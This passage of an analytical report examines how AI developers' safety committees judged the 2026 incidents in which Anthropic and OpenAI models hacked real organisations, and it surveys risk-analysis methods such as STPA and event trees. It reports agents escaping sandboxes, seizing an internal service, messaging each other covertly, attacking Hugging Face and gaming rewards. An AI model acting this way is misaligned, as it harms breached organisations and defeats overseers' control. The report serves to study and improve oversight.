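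After a bad result, a safety committee may blame someone whose decision was reasonable. Baron and Hershey recommend re-examining the decision from the viewpoint of the person who made it, at the time they made it. A company could give reviewers the original test results and recommendation without telling them what happened next. It could also include some successful releases in the review, since a careless decision that ended well would otherwise receive no scrutiny.

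## What the incidents of 2026 revealed about the companies' judgement

Between April and July 2026, models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing for hacking ability broke into the computer systems of real organisations. Neither company intended this, and both later published detailed accounts. Outsiders can therefore try to judge each decision by what people knew when they made it, as Baron and Hershey recommend.

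In most cases, the company's own records held evidence of the problem before anyone recognised how serious it was.

| Event | When it happened | When the company recognised it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | 24 July |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet without permission | 26 May | One team noticed at about the time, but the activity continued |
| OpenAI's agents access a Medicare portal | June | August |
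| OpenAI's agents take control of an internal software service | 26 June | 5 July |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July |

### Anthropic's precautions and what they missed

Anthropic gave up training progress and staff time to take precautions before it knew of any breach. In February, staff saw that a model in training was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly, and they discarded three days of training. In April, the company stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them, and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a security drive that began that month and took about 150 product engineers off their usual work.

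The earliest breaches date from the same April. The security drive had focused on Anthropic's own systems and, as the company later admitted, "missed" evaluations, especially those on outside partners' computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its models were attempting hacking exercises against fictional targets. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner, Irregular, and they attacked real systems that they mostly took for part of the exercise.

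In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In each of its four attempts at the exercise, it identified the target as real and carried on. Another model released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A third model stopped by itself after identifying its target as real.

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It suspended its cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest evidence had been available for about three months, but staff did not find it until they had a reason to look.

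Spot checks could easily have missed it. Only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. Until then, the company had generally checked only a sample of its evaluation records after the fact. It did not give the size of the sample, but if it had checked 5% of the runs at random, the chance of including any of the six would have been

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26.

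Developers switch off safeguards in hacking tests with fictional targets to measure a model's full ability, and the exercises reward persistence in getting round obstacles. This makes the tests informative, but also dangerous if the model can reach anything real. Anthropic acknowledged that such tests may appear low-risk because their targets are fictional.

On 30 July, the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By 31 August, it also blamed two alignment problems: the models might have interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. A committee that acted only on the first explanation would have closed the internet connection without changing the models' behaviour.

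### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI had already stopped one model for trying to get round its restrictions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which a limited group of employees used under monitoring. The model had instructions to post the results of one task only on an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published them on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met the same obstacle.

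OpenAI's usual tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that tracks a whole session instead of checking each action separately. It then restored limited access.

OpenAI started small, watched what happened, stopped when something went wrong and improved its tests, which is close to what supporters of judging risks by tests and experience recommend. Staff checked the new safeguards by replaying some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity. One missed action was an attempt to shut down every process the model could reach on one machine, but the command timed out. The damage might have been small even if the command had worked, but near misses easily reassure people, so a reviewer should check that the rating did not depend on the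 timeout.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July and argued that releasing the model in stages had let it find gaps before widening access. The same day, its security staff found evidence linking its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the paused model led that attack. Either way, OpenAI had known for weeks that a persistent model might look for ways out of its sandbox.

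### Three warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, describes three occasions on which staff saw part of the problem.

- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet through an internal service that supplied them with software, where they had also begun leaving messages for one another. At about the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the messages and some forbidden internet access.
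- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym and found that agents were using the software service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** The service had crashed under the agents' activity. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, and OpenAI took it offline.

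OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found, reported one to the software's maker and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's machines and copied four private code repositories.

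The decision to resume on 7 July looks poor even without hindsight. The agents had just found a previously unknown flaw and used it to take control of a service. This was strong evidence that they could find another, so repairing the known weaknesses, a good response to an ordinary fault, was not enough. A few more days of delay would have caused little disruption compared with the later pauses.

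The people who allowed the restart may not have known all of this. OpenAI wrote that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that time, although responders had identified the board on 27 June. If so, the main failure was in passing on information, as it was when engineers objected to launching *Challenger*. The technical report does not identify who approved the restart.

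OpenAI also found that this kind of behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety or security incident. A security responder who sees unusual traffic from a hacking test can reasonably conclude that the test is working as intended, while an alignment researcher might worry more about why separate agents are cooperating. The company is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must report upwards, who must be involved and who may order a pause.

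Almost everything publicly known about these three warnings comes from OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the official start, but nearly all the records they read were from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were outside their scope, so they could establish what the agents did but not how well managers responded. They also disclosed that concern that companies might stop inviting outside investigators influenced some of their drafting choices, though they stand by their conclusions.

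### Monitoring the work that seemed riskiest

On 18 August, OpenAI said its monitoring had focused on employees' use of its most advanced models and on its main reinforcement learning runs, because these could combine capable models with tools, sensitive systems and network access. It had not monitored all training and other use of models with tools. The tests behind the Hugging Face attack appear to have been among the activities it did not monitor. OpenAI estimates that its present system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

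The technical report, published eight days later, describes the earlier focus more narrowly, as employees' use of models for coding rather than research work. The difference matters because OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks as training went on. Directors would need to know whether monitors covered that run. If they did, they failed to raise an effective alarm, and OpenAI needs better monitors. If not, the company failed to watch work that it considered among its riskiest.

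Concentrating safeguards where the danger seems greatest is sensible because monitoring takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much as the work being monitored. Monitoring all of its models' work would therefore add about 20% to the computing power the models use, while monitoring only 30% of that work would add about 6%.

The problem is that the estimate of danger partly depended on a safeguard. Hacking tests probably seemed safe because they ran in a sandbox, so OpenAI gave them less of the monitoring that could have revealed the sandbox's failure. Anthropic made a similar mistake and later wrote that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. The Larch committee at least had to ask whether a model could defeat two safeguards at once.

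An early ranking of risks can also seem correct because the company watches the areas it ranked high more closely. In an invented example, a company ranks employees' use of models as high-risk and its own tests as low-risk. In a year, there are 10 incidents in the first area and 20 in the second. Monitors catch 90% of the incidents in the first area, and occasional checks catch 5% of those in the second, so the company finds nine incidents in the first and one in the second.

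| Area | Actual incidents | Share detected | Incidents on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' use | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| The company's tests | 20 | 5% | 1 |

A committee that read only the last column would think employees' use was nine times as dangerous as the tests, even though it had caused half as many incidents. The committee might then move even more monitoring to employees' use. There is also about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that the checks would find none of the incidents in the tests.

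The company could correct the error by dividing each count by the share detected, but only if it knew that share. It would do better to examine a random sample of the supposedly safe work as closely as the rest. If staff reviewed a fifth of that work this closely, the chance of missing all 20 incidents would fall to about 1%.

OpenAI still adjusts its safeguards to its estimate of the danger. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, told reporters that requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But the company now relies more on a model's capability than on the kind of work it does. OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack.

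That closes the gap that allowed the July attack to begin. It could still leave a gap for groups of weaker models, since Wijk and colleagues found that agents working together did things that none could have done alone. OpenAI says it aims to monitor all work in which a model has tools.

### What the companies changed in August

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

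The company had reached this conclusion the night before, from preliminary tests and experts' opinions. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. By 1 September it had enough evidence to decide that Astra had reached the level. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

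According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. The Astra results support this, because they would have required stronger safeguards even if no agent had escaped. But OpenAI has written that it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the breach to make its training systems more secure, so the breach seems to have prompted at least that decision. The company restarted its largest delayed run on 28 August.

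OpenAI twice assured the public that Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack. The technical report adds that a different internal model from the same family regained administrator control of OpenAI's software service on 19 July. OpenAI had trained the two models differently in the later stages, which shape much of a model's behaviour, so the assurance was accurate. A director would still have wanted to know about the related model before deciding how far to trust Astra.

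OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, staff gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI did not say how many times it ran the test. By the rule of three, even 100 trials without an attempt would be compatible with a rate as high as 3%. The test also recreated the previous failure, and future failures may be different.

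Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, and some for longer. It built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, and asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules. Under these rules, testers should verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, tell the model what it may and may not interact with, and watch the test as it runs.

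They should also check that each exercise has a solution, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way round it. OpenAI's figures support this advice. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The new controls did not end the incidents. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a restriction on internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and, by 25 September, had announced a much wider pause covering training, evaluation and other use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said its models had accessed publicly available information on the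 Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised limits and for telling users what work it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within those limits and keeping it from giving up at the first obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less readily than earlier models.

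OpenAI held back a model because of how it behaved in tests. None of the three fields that the company tracks under its 2025 framework covers whether a model will stay within its instructions, so it stopped the release over a danger that had no capability threshold. Less than four weeks earlier, it had called Astra its most aligned model. Either the good results did not fully carry over to the next version, or OpenAI had raised its standard.

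Since October, the companies have mostly announced changes to how they make decisions. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases for training and agreed to accept embedded assessors. It is unclear how much of the work it paused in September has resumed. Anthropic's delay to its next training run is notable because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it.

### What is known about the boards

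These accounts are mostly about staff and managers. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that its response teams reported regularly to executive leadership. It wrote only two things about its overseers' role: that the investigation and repairs went through its established governance processes, and what the general duties of the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee are. It did not say what either body asked, when the committee first heard about the agents, or whether the directors considered stopping anything.

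According to a TechCrunch story relayed by InternetUA on 11 September, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI did not answer a question about his view of its safety practices.

Christiano, the committee's newest member, has been more open. When he joined in September, he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour they can verify. He joined after the breach and the release of Astra, so his statement is not evidence of how the committee handled either.

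Anthropic's two posts do not mention its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company paused valuable work and reassigned many employees, so the directors very likely knew about some of it. It is unknown whether they asked for these measures, approved them or merely heard about them. The role of OpenAI's board in the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, which a manager explained, is also unknown.

The incidents are limited evidence about oversight, because a committee that pressed for the August pauses would have left the same public record as one that read about them afterwards. After the *Marchand* ruling, both boards have good reason to keep minutes on safety, and a lawsuit may eventually make those minutes public.

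### Whether the companies learned quickly or waited for harm

Supporters of judging by experience can point to how fast the companies moved once they understood what had happened. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident a day after linking it to its own agents, and within five days it stopped all work with the model that led the attack. Anthropic searched its own records because of that disclosure. OpenAI also brought in outside investigators and shared more than a thousand of its agents' records with them. The breaches were serious for the organisations concerned, but nobody is known to have been physically hurt.

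Anthropic has some experimental evidence that its earlier precautions helped. It trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that could be passed by cheating, the kind it had been removing since the spring. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly. But the experiment compares ordinary training with training on tasks chosen for their flaws, so it does not show how much harm Anthropic prevented by removing such tasks.

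Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. By late July, METR had documented dozens of incidents involving agents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

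The evidence supports the critics on the period before 20 July and the companies on much of what followed. It also suggests that the companies sometimes acted early because staff were already looking for bad behaviour and could stop the work, as when OpenAI paused its long-running model and Anthropic discarded three days of training. Hacking tests also had alarms, but the people who answered them on 27 June treated the activity as tolerable within the test. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. In both cases, more monitoring would not have been enough without a stricter rule for dismissing warnings.

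It was possible to learn from these incidents partly because of what the agents were trying to do. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Equally skilled agents with a more destructive aim could have done much more damage in the week before OpenAI made the connection. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

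OpenAI's response to the escape on 20 September is the best evidence so far that the company now acts sooner. As far as is publicly known, the escaped agent did little harm, but OpenAI stopped far more than the run in which the escape happened. In July, it had resumed testing two days after finding that agents controlled one of its services.

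## Methods from other industries for finding risks before they cause harm

OpenAI and Anthropic discovered many of the gaps in their safeguards only after agents had got through them. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have developed standard methods to look for such gaps on paper beforehand. In a 2023 study, Koessler and Schuett looked for methods that AI developers could borrow. They started from an international standard, reviewed practice in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten techniques from more than 100. They excluded techniques that don't account for rare disasters and many that deal with hardware faults, and preferred ones that can handle complex interactions and combine the views of people with different knowledge.

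Five of the ten methods are especially useful to a safety committee, and applying each to the same problem shows how they differ. Suppose the company that made Larch has built a coding agent on it and authorised the agent to fix faults in one code repository. The company wants to know what could happen if the agent acts outside that task, for example by using an employee's password to reach another system. All details and figures here are invented.

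### Scenario analysis

In a scenario analysis, people choose a few driving forces, meaning events or trends that could shape the future, and list every combination of them that is consistent. For each combination, they write a short account of how it could come about, look for risks and plan a response. For the coding agent, the driving forces could be how much it can access and whether it shares services with other agents.

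| | The agent works alone | Many agents share services |
|---|---|---|
| It can reach one repository | It weakens a test so that its faulty code passes | Agents leave instructions for one another in the code |
| It can reach other company systems | It uses an employee's password to finish a task | One agent finds a way out and hundreds copy it |

The committee can then ask which safeguards would work in each case. For example, a sandbox doesn't stop an agent from weakening a test, because the agent does this inside its own repository.

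The last scenario is easy to write now because it resembles what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Koessler and Schuett warn that the technique gives no guidance on choosing the driving forces. If the committee had instead chosen the agent's skill and its number of users as the driving forces, it would have had four sensible scenarios but might not have considered agents cooperating. Koessler and Schuett also warn that there is little evidence that the resulting scenarios come true.

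Scenarios are more useful for recognising early signs of trouble than for prediction. OpenAI's staff noticed agents exchanging messages in May and June. People who had already thought through a scenario in which agents cooperate might have taken those messages more seriously.

### Pooling estimates with the Delphi technique

To estimate how likely a scenario is, a committee can use the Delphi technique, which researchers first developed for military purposes. A facilitator sends experts the same questions, and each answers alone, with reasons. The facilitator shares the answers and reasons without names, and the experts revise their estimates. They usually stop after two to four rounds, when they agree or no longer change their minds. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior engineer to disagree with a research director.

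Suppose the Larch company asks five specialists how many of the coding agent's next million runs will include an attempt to act outside its task. They answer 20, 300, 1,000, 5,000 and 40,000. Their reasons show that the lowest estimate covers only deliberate attempts, while the highest includes harmless slips such as opening the wrong folder. The facilitator clarifies the question, and they now answer 500, 800, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000.

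The middle estimate is still 1,000, but the highest is now 10 times the lowest instead of 2,000 times. Much of the apparent disagreement about risk came from different interpretations of the question. The committee should still ask what the agreement is based on, because five people who have read the same internal test report are not independent sources.

Koessler and Schuett report that the technique usually produces more accurate near-term forecasts than averaging separate opinions or holding an ordinary group discussion. They found only one study of its long-term accuracy, in which a panel correctly predicted the outcome of 14 of 18 possible developments in American mental health care over 30 years. Unprecedented events are much harder to forecast.

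In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied a version of the technique to advanced AI. They asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. The experts estimated how much AI would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, given the hardest hacking exercise the AI could solve. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again.

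The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that one step of an attack would succeed. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the exercises became harder, so these estimates were least reliable for the most capable models. Experts whose answers were far from the group's average should generally have been less sure of them, but some showed little sign of extra doubt. A committee should therefore be wary of giving an estimate more weight just because the expert sounds confident.

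This one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, a process that can take weeks or months. To cover nine scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five invented experts. The results suggested that the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. But in the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

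A committee could not repeat this exercise before every release, but it could put three or four important questions to a panel.

### Bow tie analysis

A bow tie diagram shows which safeguards stand between a cause and its consequences. Analysts put the undesired event (in the Larch example, the agent acting outside its task) in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They then add the safeguards meant to interrupt each path. More detailed versions also show what could defeat each safeguard.

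| Side of the diagram | Cause or consequence | Safeguard | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | The task has no legitimate solution | Staff check that each task is possible | A deadline leads them to skip the check |
| Left | The agent finds an employee's password | Passwords expire quickly | Staff make exceptions and never cancel them |
| Right | The agent copies private data | A monitor alerts staff, who stop the agent | The alert waits overnight |
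| Right | The agent damages another team's code | Staff restore a backup | The agent can alter the backups |

Directors can read such a diagram without knowing how the model works. They can look for a path with no safeguard, or find a safeguard that appears on many paths and ask who maintains it. Koessler and Schuett recommend the technique partly because it is quick, though they note that it often records what people already know.

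The diagram's weakness is that it draws each path as a straight line. If the agent used the stolen password to switch off the monitor, a cause on the left would disable a safeguard on the right, and the diagram would not show that connection.

### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson and others developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find how accidents can happen when every part works as intended but the parts interact badly. In an aircraft, for example, the wheel-speed signal may briefly fall to zero while the anti-skid system is working. The brake controllers may then register the aircraft's state incorrectly and fail to brake properly.

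Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as the theft of customers' data, and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. In the Larch example, engineers instruct the agent, the agent changes the code, and a monitor reports to the security team, which can stop the agent.

The analysts then consider how each command could be unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists four ways, which the following table applies to the command to stop the agent.

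| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Each team thinks another has the authority |
| It causes harm itself | The agent stops halfway through changing a database |
| It comes at the wrong time | The agent has already copied the data |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | Staff restart the agent before they understand what happened |

Finally, they look for the reasons. A stop command might come too late because the monitor reads a session only after it ends, or because the person on call needs a manager's approval. Nothing has broken in either case, so someone looking only for faulty parts would miss the problem. OpenAI's early restart of its hacking tests in July 2026 fits the last row of the table.

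STPA takes a lot of work. Mylius describes a pilot at Google, which did not involve AI, on the reliability of an online service. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects that had probably contributed to at least four major incidents. Koessler and Schuett suggest starting with a bow tie and using STPA for the more complex problems. They also note that experts dispute whether STPA finds more causes than older methods or only different ones.

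#### STPA and an internal coding agent

In June 2026, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent used inside a typical AI developer (*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*). They reconstructed the developer's safeguards from documents published by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

An STPA analysis identified late stop commands as a hazard. A related method for examining early plans revealed four important duties for which the public documents named nobody: maintaining the rules on access, assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, and ordering a pause or restriction. The documents gave someone the authority to widen a model's use but did not give anyone the authority to narrow it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began writing rules on who may order a pause, which suggests that at least this gap was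 real.

Carlucci and colleagues did not predict the attack or show that any company had all these weaknesses. They had no access to internal records, and they used language models to suggest some of the possible failures. Other analysts might have drawn the system differently. But they found a plausible gap in authority without failure rates or access to the model under study. A committee could check for this gap by asking who may stop the agent overnight.

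*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) presents a general list of ways people could lose control of an AI system, built using STPA, and applies it to a hypothetical surveillance system. The list does not yet fully cover self-improving systems or groups of agents, and the gap on groups of agents is serious given the Hugging Face attack.

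### Risk matrices and their faults

After listing risks, many organisations use a risk matrix to decide which to deal with first. The matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Staff rate each risk on both scales, usually from 1 to 5, and the square it falls in determines its priority. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the technique because it is easy to use and lets a company compare very different risks, but they describe several faults.

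The rating depends on how finely staff divide the risks. Suppose the company rates a yearly chance of 1% to 10% as "unlikely" and 10% to 50% as "possible". A 20% chance that the agent acts outside its task is then "possible". If staff divide that risk into five causes with a 4% chance each, all five are "unlikely" and may drop off the committee's agenda, although the total danger is about the same.

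The categories can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the grid treats every loss between $10 million and $100 million as "moderate".

| Risk | Yearly chance | Loss | Rating | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent copies customers' data | 9% | $90 million | Unlikely, moderate | $8.1 million |
| The agent damages another team's code | 11% | $11 million | Possible, moderate | $1.2 million |

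The code damage gets the higher priority, even though the data theft has nearly seven times the expected loss. Ratings also can't be added together, because two risks in the lowest category don't necessarily equal one in the category above.

The likelihood rating for an emerging risk may be little more than a guess. Koessler and Schuett suggest that companies could instead rate vulnerability, meaning how easily the danger could get past the safeguards. A vulnerability rating suits the coding agent better because staff can test whether the sandbox holds, but have no record of disasters to estimate likelihood from. A company could also give severity more weight, so that an unlikely catastrophe stays on the agenda.

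### Event trees and dependent failures

A committee that wants numbers instead of categories can use an event tree. Nuclear engineers first applied event trees on a large scale in the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. The tree starts with an event such as a loss of coolant and splits at each safeguard into two branches, one where it works and one where it fails. Engineers use fault trees to work backwards from a safeguard's failure to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. As *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains, the probabilities come from operating records, component tests and expert judgement.

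Suppose the coding agent tries to act outside its task in 1 run in 1,000, the middle estimate from the Delphi panel. Suppose also that containment, such as the sandbox, fails 1 time in 100, and that monitoring misses 1 escape in 10. On average, a million runs would then have the following outcomes.

| Path through the tree | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent makes no attempt | 999,000 |
| It makes an attempt and containment holds | 990 |
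| It escapes and the monitor catches it | 9 |
| It escapes and the monitor misses it | 1 |

The last row is the serious failure:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1.

Like the first estimate in the Larch safety case, this calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. But the tests behind these figures could have missed a weakness that defeats both safeguards, such as a password that opens the sandbox and also switches off the monitor. If this happened in 5% of attempts, 50 of the 1,000 attempts would end in an undetected escape, and independent failures would add about one more. Engineers use the term "dependent failures" for failures that share a cause.

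The shared weakness also means the company should fix the password before improving the monitor. A monitor that missed a tenth as many escapes would cut serious failures only from about 51 to about 50. If the safeguards were independent, it would cut them from 1 to 0.1.

A company can also create dependence gradually. Carlucci and colleagues describe how permission exceptions could pile up, staff could remove alarms that rarely find anything, and reviewers could have more and more code to check. People would make each change for a sensible reason, usually to work faster, but the safeguards would weaken together. The same happens suddenly if a company replaces the model but keeps a monitor set up for the old one.

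### Whether safety committees use these methods

Researchers outside the main AI developers carried out the studies of advanced AI described here, and none of the studies identifies a developer whose safety committee uses one of these methods. In the closest example, OpenAI consulted professional forecasters before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and they predicted that delaying the release would reduce competitive pressure. Koessler and Schuett do not describe this consultation as a Delphi exercise.

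Mylius found that published safety frameworks also mentioned no systematic method of finding hazards, though they did mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, most of the twelve companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. These findings concern what companies wrote in 2025 or earlier, so a committee could be using such a method privately. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases since then, and their writers may well use some of these techniques.

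The EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to model severe risks with "state of the art" methods but does not specify which methods qualify. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and found no consensus on which ones do. A developer can therefore follow the Code without using any of the methods described here.

### How well the methods transfer to AI

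Critics of borrowing these methods argue that AI has no stable components, no reliable failure rates and no complete list of hazards. Each criticism is partly true, but matters much more for some methods than for others.

#### Stable components

A strong objection to relying on bow ties and event trees alone is that AI systems change quickly and an agent may find a path that analysts did not draw. A valve in a nuclear plant works much the same way from year to year, while an AI developer may replace its model every few months. Bow ties and event trees also handle interactions poorly. Koessler and Schuett left event trees out of their ten techniques because event trees reduce a complex risk to yes-or-no events in a straight chain. Carlucci and colleagues used neither method because both trace accidents to the failure of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual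 loss of control may not have. STPA handles interactions better, but analysts still have to update their map of the system whenever the company changes the model or what it can access.

#### Failure rates

Carlucci and colleagues correctly argue that numerical estimates do not work for a catastrophic loss of control, because it has never happened and there is no established way to divide it into steps. Asking a panel of experts does not solve the problem, since Jackson and colleagues found that experts also struggle when they have no data.

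The objection is weaker for an agent that merely acts outside its task. Companies can count attempts in their records, much as Anthropic counted breaches. They can also stage escapes and measure how many the monitor misses. An event tree for the coding agent could therefore be based partly on evidence, although the figures might not apply to the next model.

#### A complete list of hazards

No method, including STPA, guarantees a complete list. Workshop participants pointed out that many current risk models may give only a lower bound on the total danger, because they cover only some of the ways it could arise. A committee should therefore not treat a low estimate as proof of safety, though a high one is still a reason to act.

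#### What weak numbers can still show

Defenders reply that the methods expose assumptions even when the numbers are unreliable. Murray and colleagues argue that published figures let experts find exactly where they disagree. Jackson and colleagues add that two models can give very different totals but still identify the same safeguard as the most helpful.

The coding agent example supports their view. The shared password accounts for about 98% of serious failures whether the agent makes an attempt in 1 run in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The password would remain the larger problem as long as it defeated both safeguards in at least about 0.1% of attempts. So the committee could be badly wrong about the figures and still be right to fix the password first.

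A safety committee could not safely use a tree of risk estimates to claim that only one run in a million will end in serious failure. Most models of AI risk assume that their estimates are independent, according to Jackson and colleagues, and checking this becomes harder as a model grows. Five estimates form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten estimates form 45. A small tree that people can examine may be more useful than a detailed one with many untested assumptions.

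The defenders are most clearly right about scenario analysis, bow ties and STPA, because people can use all three without probabilities. They are right about Delphi when the committee reads the experts' reasons as well as the final figure. Their argument is weakest for risk matrices, because two people can both rate a risk "unlikely" when one means 1% and the other means 9%. If a committee uses a matrix, staff should write down the estimate and the reasons behind each rating.

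Companies cannot get the missing failure rates from analysis on paper, but they can fill some of the gap by recording precursors, which are smaller events and faults that form part of a known path to a serious accident.

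## How other industries learn from small failures

A safety committee can learn from small failures only if people report them and somebody works out how close each one came to disaster. Aviation, nuclear power, the chemical industry and NASA all improved how they do both after major accidents that smaller failures had foreshadowed.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. A few weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and survived. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, United shared news of that incident only within the company. AI developers had a comparable problem in 2026, when Anthropic began searching its records for breaches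 only after OpenAI had disclosed one.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. Pilots had good reason not to tell the FAA about their mistakes, because it can fine them and suspend their licences. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that the FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish anyone in aviation, to collect the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976, largely with FAA money, but it pays for the system's director itself, which helps keep the system independent.

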